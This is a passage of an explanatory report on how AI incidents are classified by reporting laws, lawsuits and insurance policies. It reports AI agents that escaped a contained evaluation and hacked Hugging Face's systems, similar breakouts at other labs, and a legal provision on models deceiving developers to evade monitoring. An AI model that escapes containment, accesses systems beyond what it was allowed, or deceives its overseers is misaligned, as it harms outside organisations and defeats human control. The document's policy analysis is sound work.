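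The first prominent test came just before that date. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, during an internal evaluation.

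OpenAI also told the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. One reason is that the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear whether it still applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and attacks real systems (MLex, 2026). That question would matter more if a breakout involved only unreleased models.

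By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report that the Commission had asked the two companies for more information about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The reports the Commission had received by then therefore probably did not give it a full count.

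### California's "critical safety incident"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
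- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The pharmacy overdose is far below these thresholds, and giving a wrong answer about tablets does not amount to evading the developer's control.

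Deception is the only item on the list that does not require harm. If a model hid its activity from its developer's monitoring software, the developer might have to report the event even if nobody was injured. The provision applies only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Article 3(49) of the AI Act has no equivalent. The deception provision is the only one of these rules aimed directly at something like an alignment failure.

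Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the report to include the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. Developers file through a confidential state channel, and their reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. Until the first summary appears, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have filed any reports.

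About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The simplest explanation is that the loss-of-control provision requires death or bodily injury, and the breach caused neither. The deception provision is more debatable because the agents did get past OpenAI's controls. But OpenAI had told them to hack as part of the test, and a regulator would have to decide whether breaking out of a test environment is a "deceptive technique" or only a technical one. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered any mandatory disclosure under existing laws.

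The AI Incident Database lists the breach, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies it as an incident because a malfunction led directly to the attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, but none of them triggered SB 53.

Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act to replace its original definition with one close to California's, including the provision on deception. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. That is a shorter deadline than the EU's for most harms, but the EU allows only two days for critical infrastructure. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* presents the New York deadline as more demanding than European rules in general. The deadline applies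 only to events that meet the definition, and a second Hugging Face breach could raise the same doubts in New York.

### A rule with a mechanical trigger

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named car manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes since 2021, without deciding whether the software caused them. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), reporting depends mainly on the crash's consequences and on whether the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

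If a driver switches off her car's driver assistance 25 seconds before she hits a cyclist, the manufacturer must report the crash once it has notice of it, even if the software did not contribute to the crash. The same applies if she tried to switch the system on, even if the car rejected the attempt.

The order distinguishes automated driving systems, which are meant to do all of the driving at least in some conditions, from "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver stays attentive. For either kind, the company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if an air bag deploys, or if any vehicle involved strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, the company must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing. It reports less serious crashes involving automated driving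 monthly if, for example, the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

The reporting period begins when the company has notice, which NHTSA defines broadly. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month in files anyone can download. Companies can ask it to withhold three fields: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative. One crash can generate several reports, because a company must update its report when it learns something new and two companies may hold different information. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the files include an identifier for matching reports of the same crash, though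 it can be wrong or missing.

The rule removes most disagreements about how to classify a crash, but it does not ensure that companies detect every one. Automated driving systems tend to record and transmit a lot of data, so their operators usually know about a crash at once. The maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA therefore warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes because it detects more of them. This can make that manufacturer look more dangerous than one that misses more crashes.

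### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who reports | System | Harm threshold | Near misses | Deadline | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | High-risk AI system | One of four harms, mostly "serious" | No | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | No duty to publish |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | No | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code adds limits of 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish |
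| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Frontier model | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, except for deception | Only through the deception provision | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer | Frontier model | Closely follows California's | Closely follows California's | 72 hours | Reports go to the state |
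| NHTSA's standing order | Named manufacturers and operators | Automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance | A crash with listed consequences | No | 5 days, or monthly for lesser crashes | Monthly public data, with limited redactions |

### Whether the definitions are too narrow

These rules leave out many harms that most people would call serious. In California, a model that escaped its developer's control and emptied thousands of bank accounts would not meet the loss-of-control provision unless someone suffered bodily injury. It might qualify as a catastrophe, but only if the loss were large enough. A chatbot that persuaded a teenager to stop eating might cause bodily injury while still under its developer's control, so the loss-of-control provision might not apply either. The EU rules cover a broader range of harms, but for most systems the reporting duty applies only to high-risk uses,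 and it will have little effect before December 2027.

Contributors to Tech Policy Press raise a different objection to the draft EU guidance. They argue that it assumes one system failing on one occasion, whereas several AI agents may interact and cause harm that builds up across many small events. If each event is too minor to report, a provider could comply fully and the authority would not learn of the pattern. The same could happen with a single chatbot that slightly misleads many people.

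The 2025 amendments to the US crash order ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes in which the only qualifying consequence was a tow. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, criticised NHTSA for this change. A car can need towing after a violent crash that injures nobody, and such a crash may reveal the same defect as a fatal one.

There is still a reasonable case for narrow definitions. Each report takes up the company's time and the authority's attention, and a regulator with thousands of trivial reports may overlook the one that matters. NHTSA gave reducing unnecessary burdens as a reason for its amendments, which also ended compulsory monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. Broad definitions can also be vague. DLA Piper describes wide industry criticism of terms in the EU definition that the Act does not define, and a company that cannot tell what is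 reportable may report everything or very little. A narrow duty to report also need not limit what a regulator may investigate, since NHTSA can open an inquiry into events that involved no crash.

Companies know much more about their models than governments do. LawAI argues that mandatory reports help close this gap because companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach even though California did not require it to, and afterwards asked the state for a tougher law. But Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and made it public. If the victim had been a small firm that noticed nothing, California would have learned of the breach only if OpenAI chose to disclose it.

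Legislators could deal with this without requiring reports of every minor harm. NHTSA's order shows that a reporting trigger can be narrow and easy to apply if it rests on something observable, such as an air bag deployment. A comparable trigger for AI developers might be a model gaining unauthorized access to a computer system outside the company. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach whether or not anyone was hurt, and nobody would have had to decide whether the model had been deceptive.

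## How a lawsuit turns an AI harm into a cause of action

Regulators can order a company to report an incident, but judges consider one only if somebody sues. The claimant's lawyer decides what kind of wrong to allege, looking for a legal ground whose elements the client can prove and a defendant who can afford to pay. Why the AI system failed may hardly matter. In the pharmacy case, for example, proof that nobody had tested the chatbot might be enough.

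Lawyers can label a harm in terms very different from the categories in an incident taxonomy. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, and that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. A coder using the MIT domain taxonomy would probably classify the harm as misinformation, unreliability or overreliance. By alleging unlicensed practice, the parents' lawyers can argue that ChatGPT should not have produced a schedule at all, regardless of why the schedule was bad.

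The table gives the main grounds in simplified form. The rules vary between countries and, in the United States, between states.

| Cause of action | Main harm covered | What the claimant must show about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Injury or damage to property; sometimes financial loss | The defendant took too little care in building, testing or using it, and this caused the harm |
| Product liability | Injury or damage to property | It was a product with a defective design or inadequate warnings, and the defect caused the harm |
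| Misrepresentation | Loss from relying on a false statement | It gave a false or misleading answer, and the claimant reasonably relied on it |
| Defamation | Damage to reputation | It stated false facts about the claimant to someone else, and the defendant was at fault |
| Discrimination | Unfair treatment in areas such as employment | It treated people differently because of a protected trait, or put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage |
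| Copyright infringement | Unauthorised copying | The developer copied a protected work, or the output reproduced one, and no exception applies |

A claimant can win on any of these grounds without showing whether the system lacked ability or pursued the wrong goal, though showing this might help to prove carelessness or a defect.

### Negligence and misrepresentation

A plaintiff claiming negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and duty can be especially hard to establish for a new technology. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the judge agrees, the negligence claim could fail even if the plaintiff is right about what ChatGPT wrote.

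Negligent misrepresentation covers careless false statements. The best-known AI example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which excluded requests made after travel.

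Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the answer was misleading, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care over it. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents said, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He awarded C$650.88 in damages.

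Moffatt, who had no lawyer, never mentioned negligent misrepresentation. Rivers inferred that claim from Moffatt's statement that they had relied on the chatbot. Air Canada did not tell Rivers what kind of system the chatbot was. It may have been a language model that invented a policy, or a fixed script that nobody had updated. An engineer would want to know which, but Rivers could decide the case without knowing. The decision has limited legal weight because it binds no other court. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

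### Defamation

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI over a false statement ChatGPT made about him to a journalist, Frederick Riehl. Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and it wrote that Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was invented.

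In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) sets out her three grounds. The first was that a statement is defamatory under Georgia law only if readers could understand it as describing actual facts. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood ChatGPT's output that way. He had received made-up answers from ChatGPT before, it had shown him warnings about errors, and the lawsuit was too recent to be in the model's training data.

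The second ground was fault. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people at random. According to the ABA Journal, Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent simply because it knows it can make a mistake. Walters needed evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position does and how OpenAI fell short, and he had none. The third ground was damage, since Walters admitted he had suffered none.

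In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that the case settles little. Goldman also sees a problem with Cason's reliance on OpenAI's "industry-leading" precautions, because the largest company more or less sets the standard by which judges will measure it. The first ground matters most for classification, because it made the legal category depend partly on who read the answer. If Riehl had believed the accusation and broadcast it, the same output might have been defamatory.

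### Discrimination

A claimant can use discrimination law to challenge an AI system's results without knowing how the system works. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, which sells applicant-screening tools to employers, and had been rejected every time. Mobley is Black, is over forty and has anxiety and depression. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which made it plausible that no human had read the application.

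Workday objected that it supplied software and was not Mobley's prospective employer. Judge Rita Lin noted that the federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers let its software reject candidates, which employers traditionally do themselves, so Workday could be liable as their agent. She rejected the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it found workers for its customers.

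Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical supplier whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use the tool without knowing this have not discriminated intentionally, so nobody is liable for intentional discrimination unless the supplier can be liable as an agent.

She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not adequately alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She allowed his claims of *disparate impact*, which concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, whether or not anyone intends it. An incident coder may have to leave the technical cause blank in such a case. The MIT causal taxonomy also includes intent, which a plaintiff does not have to prove in a disparate impact claim.

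The case has continued for more than three years. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim, so a single lawsuit may cover a very large number of rejections. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that she again refused to dismiss claims in June 2026. Those claims concerned disability discrimination and California employment law, according to Sunil (2026), in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called Workday's argument that the state's civil rights laws did not apply "odd". None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

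### Copyright

A copyright claim may involve no failure by an AI system. In the United States, the owner of a work must show that the defendant copied it without permission, and the defendant may reply that the copying was fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training of its Claude models on books was fair use, but that its collection of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The piracy claim concerned how Anthropic acquired the books and did not depend on Claude's output, yet a ranking of AI failures by legal payout would put this case near the top.

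### Whether a chatbot app is a product

Someone who sues a manufacturer under strict product liability has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. For AI, such a claim depends on whether software that produces words is a product.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide in 2024, aged 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose "Characters" imitate fictional people, and she alleged that he had become addicted to it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under that ruling, product claims can cover the failure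 to check users' ages and the programming of Characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering, while a Character's remarks about suicide are closer to ideas.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Goldman also argues that design choices are a form of expression, and that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check that the government may not constitutionally require. The age-check argument has weakened since June 2025, when the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages. Goldman's first argument is harder to answer, because a model's tendency to agree with its users seems like a design choice when developers shape it through training, but users encounter it only as words.

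Character Technologies also argued that its chatbots' output was speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway had overlooked the expressive decisions developers make when they train a model. If higher courts accept this view, some claims may fail no matter how strong the evidence of harm is.

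Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google in January 2026, so her case will not decide the question. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The argument has moved to other cases. In one, covered in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University attack disputes OpenAI's claim to the same constitutional protection.

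### The EU's new product liability rules

European legislators have settled part of this question in Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Information is not a product under the directive, so European judges may face a version of Conway's problem. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. The pharmacy could argue that a wrong dose from a chatbot is also just information, and the patient could reply that the software producing it was defective.

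The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, except data used even partly for work. Only individuals can claim. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability under these rules. The directive would therefore not cover Moffatt's airfare or Mobley's rejections, though other laws might help both claimants. An unlawfully biased hiring system could cause a "serious incident" under the AI Act without giving anyone a claim under this directive.

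Claimants still have to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but the directive makes proof easier in several ways:

- If the claimant's case is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
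- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. Suppose the pharmacy's patient cannot find out why the chatbot doubled her dose. A judge could find the chatbot defective because the pharmacy withheld its test results, or because an expert could not reasonably reconstruct the cause. The judgment would record a defect that nobody had identified. This is fair to the patient, who could not have investigated the model herself, but an engineer could learn little from it.

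A directive takes effect through national law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs. If a country is late, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Products already on the market stay under the old rules. For some years, two Europeans hurt by similar chatbots may therefore have different rights because they live in different countries or because one chatbot went on sale earlier. Each state also keeps its own negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in AI cases but abandoned it in 2025.

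### Several claims from one death

Lawyers usually plead every ground that might succeed, because a judge may reject some of them. Garcia sued over one death, with claims for product liability, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive trade practices and several other wrongs. Each claim covered a different part of the story. The deceptive practices claim concerned Characters that insisted they were real people. A Florida statutory claim concerned sexual conversations with a minor, and the failure to warn claim rested partly on what Garcia would have done had she known the dangers. Conway dismissed only part of the case, including a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over another teenager's death, also combines several grounds.

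Multiple defendants complicate the record further. Garcia sued both Google and the company that ran the app, and Google objected that it had neither made nor distributed it. Conway accepted that Google might be liable as a component maker, because the complaint alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app depended on Google's computing services. Garcia had an obvious reason to look for such a theory, since Google could pay far more than a start-up. Researchers therefore can't assume that every defendant is a company whose AI failed.

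The claims in a complaint are allegations. When a defendant asks for dismissal at the start of a case, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would justify a remedy. Conway therefore found only that Garcia had alleged enough for the case to continue, not that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. News stories can blur the difference between an allegation and a finding, and incident databases depend heavily on news stories.

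The same caution applies to three more suits against OpenAI, which Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing claimants, announced in October 2026. The suits accuse OpenAI of negligence over a 15-year-old's death and harm to users' mental health. Negligence is what the lawyers hope to prove. They may also choose their words with insurance in mind, because the allegations in a complaint can decide whether an insurer must pay for the defence, as in a recent ruling on Meta's insurers.

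### Harms that leave no legal record

Most AI incidents never reach a courtroom. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository and reports that only a few led to legal action. Some victims have no claim. Walters's case failed partly because he had lost nothing, and a voter who reads an AI-generated lie about an election will seldom have suffered damage for which a court can award money.

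Other victims have claims too small to be worth bringing. Moffatt's loss would have paid for very little of a lawyer's time. The case exists because British Columbia has a cheap tribunal that decides disputes on documents, and because Moffatt had kept a screenshot. Another passenger given the same wrong answer could easily have accepted Air Canada's offer of a $200 coupon.

There may also be nobody to sue. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AIID. Many deepfake incidents had no known developer or deployer, although the public demanded action over these more than over any other kind. Knowing who was responsible did not guarantee accountability either. Only 48 incidents had a tagged response, usually a public acknowledgement by the developer or deployer. Organisations seemed to receive more substantial responses than individual users did,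 but this finding is tentative because the database is not a representative sample.

Some disputes go to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge. Companies often put arbitration clauses in their terms of service, sometimes with a ban on class actions. Arbitrators usually hear cases in private and do not publish their decisions. The clauses generally bind only people who agreed to them, which skews the public record toward claims by people who did not agree. For example, a person defamed by a chatbot's answer to someone else can go to court, but the user who received the answer may have to arbitrate.

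Other cases settle before a court decides what happened. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the companies had agreed "in principle" to settle several suits. Duffy, reporting for CNN, counted four besides Garcia's, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not available. Settling can bring a grieving family compensation sooner and spare them a trial, but it leaves no finding about what the chatbot did or whether it caused the death. A company may also settle a weak claim to avoid publicity, so a settlement is poor evidence for or against the claim.

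Even when a case continues, outsiders may not see all the evidence. Part of the file in the Walters case was sealed for about five months. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County opened it with its *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) after a request from a non-party, a legal clinic at New York University. Neither Walters nor OpenAI opposed the request, and without it the documents might still be sealed.

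### How much courts find out

Lawyers may reasonably reply that these gaps are a tradeoff for more careful work. Parties in a lawsuit can demand internal documents, question witnesses under oath and challenge each other's experts, whereas a database editor often has only a newspaper article. Walters admitted under questioning that he had lost nothing, and a reporter could not have compelled him to answer.

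Courts also apply more demanding tests of causation than incident databases do. An AIID editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI. A claimant may have to pass that test and others. In Florida, for example, a failure to warn claim fails if the plaintiff already knew the product's risks, because a warning would have made no difference. The product could still have caused the injury, so a lost lawsuit does not prove that an incident database was wrong to list the event.

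The greater scrutiny applies only to cases that reach the stage where judges weigh evidence. Conway ruled before either side had presented evidence about the chatbot, and Lin's 2024 ruling came at the same stage. When judges do weigh evidence, they mostly depend on what the parties choose to present. Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare because Air Canada offered no other, and he assumed that any better evidence would have hurt the airline's case. Cason concluded that OpenAI had made great efforts to reduce errors, relying on OpenAI's own expert, whom Walters did not try to rebut.

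A judgment is strong evidence on points that both sides contested with witnesses and documents, but on other points it may give a researcher less information than a good news report. Neither Cason nor Rivers required an explanation of the fault inside the system, because neither case depended on it.

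## How an insurance policy decides whether an AI loss counts

When someone sues a business over its AI system, the business usually asks an insurer to pay for its lawyers and any damages. The insurer's claims handler looks for a policy that might apply, then checks whether an event or claim has triggered it and whether it covers that type of loss. The handler then looks for exclusions and works out how many losses there were. Any of these steps can leave a loss unpaid, often without anyone learning why the AI system failed.

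### The line of insurance

*First-party* cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, while *third-party* (or liability) cover pays for claims others bring against the policyholder. If the pharmacy takes its faulty chatbot offline for a week, the lost sales are a first-party loss. The patient's claim for her injuries is a third-party loss.

Liability insurers often owe two duties. The *duty to defend* requires the insurer to pay for lawyers if the claimant's allegations might fall within the policy. The *duty to indemnify* requires it to pay a settlement or judgment if the policy actually covers the loss. The duty to defend is usually broader, and it can be worth more to a company facing thousands of weak claims.

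Businesses buy insurance in separate lines. The table gives typical requirements, although policy wordings vary. Leung and colleagues identify most of the AI questions in the last column.

| Line | What must usually happen | Main losses covered | A question AI raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | An accident causes injury or damage, or the policyholder commits a listed offence such as libel | Third-party injury, property damage and some harm to reputation | Can a deliberate design choice cause an accident? |
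| Cyber | Someone gains unauthorised access, or private data leaks | First-party recovery costs and lost income; third-party privacy claims | Is tricking a chatbot with a hostile prompt "unauthorised access"? |
| Technology errors and omissions | A client claims that a technology product or service failed | The client's financial loss | Does the policy cover AI that the company built itself? |
| Crime | Theft or fraud directly causes a loss | The policyholder's stolen money or property | Does a deepfake of an executive meet the policy's definition of fraud? |
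| Employment practices | A worker or job applicant alleges discrimination or similar treatment | Defence costs and damages | Did the employer control its software for bias? |
| Directors' and officers' | Someone alleges wrongdoing in the running of the company | Claims against managers, and often investors' claims against the company | Did managers knowingly exaggerate what their AI could do? |

One event can involve several types of insurance. If an employee transfers money after a video call with a fake executive, a cyber policy with a deepfake endorsement (an added clause) might pay for the investigation, while coverage for the missing money would depend on the wording of the crime policy. The law firm Fenwick considers cyber policies currently the most stable source of cover for AI risks, because many insurers treat AI as an extension of familiar dangers such as data breaches and fraud.

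### The trigger and the type of loss

An *occurrence* policy, the usual form of general liability insurance, covers injury or damage that happens during the policy period, even if the victim sues years later. A *claims-made* policy covers claims made during the policy period, usually only if the mistake happened after a specified date. Technology, employment practices and directors' policies are mostly claims-made. First-party cyber and crime cover often depends on when the policyholder discovers the loss, so an AI agent's unnoticed mistake may not trigger cover for months.

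The difference matters when insurers change their policy wording. Suppose the overdose happens in November 2026, the pharmacy's insurers add AI exclusions to every policy on 1 January 2027, and the patient's letter arrives that March. An occurrence policy from 2026 could still pay. A claims-made policy from 2026 would ordinarily not, because no claim arrived that year, and the 2027 policy has the exclusion. The AIID would list the overdose under 2026 in either case.

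The policy must also cover the type of loss. General liability covers bodily injury, and judges in many US states do not count emotional distress alone as bodily injury. It also covers damage to tangible property, which the standard US form defines to exclude electronic data. An AI agent that wiped a customer's database would cause no "property damage" under that form, although an incident coder might well record harm to property. A customer who overpays because a chatbot misquoted a price has suffered only a financial loss, which general liability usually does not cover.

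Technology errors and omissions policies have roughly the opposite gap, since they cover clients' financial losses but often exclude bodily injury. If an outside firm built the pharmacy's chatbot, that firm's policy might cover the pharmacy's claim for lost sales but not the injured patient's claim.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the vast majority of risk from AI agents is in silent cover, mainly in cyber, professional and general liability policies that do not mention AI, and that insurers have not priced this risk. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would benefit if businesses decided their old policies were inadequate. But other specialists also treat silent cover as widespread. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told the trade magazine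 Insurance Journal that traditional liability policies may cover AI risks because they do not explicitly exclude them.

Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware caused enormous damage in 2017, some businesses claimed on policies written without such attacks in mind. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then required its insurers to make clear whether their property policies covered cyber losses.

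In the United States, much of the new AI wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy forms. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, which Verisk described to Insurance Journal:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
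- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel and some breaches of privacy.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form of cover for products and completed work.

If the pharmacy's policy included CG 40 47, the insurer would have a strong argument for refusing the overdose claim. CG 40 48 would not affect that claim, but it could remove cover if the chatbot falsely accused a doctor of malpractice.

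CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". Its open-ended list of examples includes text, images, audio, video and code. Because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how the policyholder used it, a language model that only sorts job applications into two piles could qualify. A simpler hiring program that produces a score is harder to classify, because the parties could argue over whether a score is a "response".

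The endorsement also does not specify who must be using the AI. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", an association of independent insurance agents, describes a similar problem in the exclusions insurers have filed this year. Their definitions do not distinguish a company's internal tools from AI services it gets from others, and the presenters expected a "broad sweep" when claims arrive.

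The phrase "arising out of" could extend the exclusion further. Judges in many US states read it to require only a loose causal connection, although they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer. Suppose a roofing firm asks a chatbot to draft a safety checklist, a manager edits it, and a worker later drops a slate on a passer-by. An AIID editor would not count this as an AI incident if the accident would probably have happened without the chatbot. The firm's insurer might still argue that the injury arose out of generative AI because the checklist was part of how the firm planned the job.

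The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion, not limited to generative AI, for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies (the last of which cover the managers of employee benefit plans). Leung and colleagues identify it as form PC 51380, filed in late 2025. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion applies to the use or development of AI, a company's AI policies and procedures, and breaches of legal duties concerning its use of AI. It also applies when a policyholder fails to recognise that someone else's content came from AI. An accountant who relied on a client's forged, AI-generated invoice might have no cover for the mistake.

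A policy can exclude AI losses even if none of its exclusions has "AI" in the title. Fenwick advises policyholders to read the definitions, application forms and other parts of a policy together, because these can remove AI risks from cover while the policy still appears neutral.

### How widely insurers use the exclusions

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of policies with an AI exclusion. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force, but these are regulatory filings, not policies. US insurers generally file policy forms state by state, so one company can account for dozens of records. A filing permits the insurer to use a form but doesn't show how often it does.

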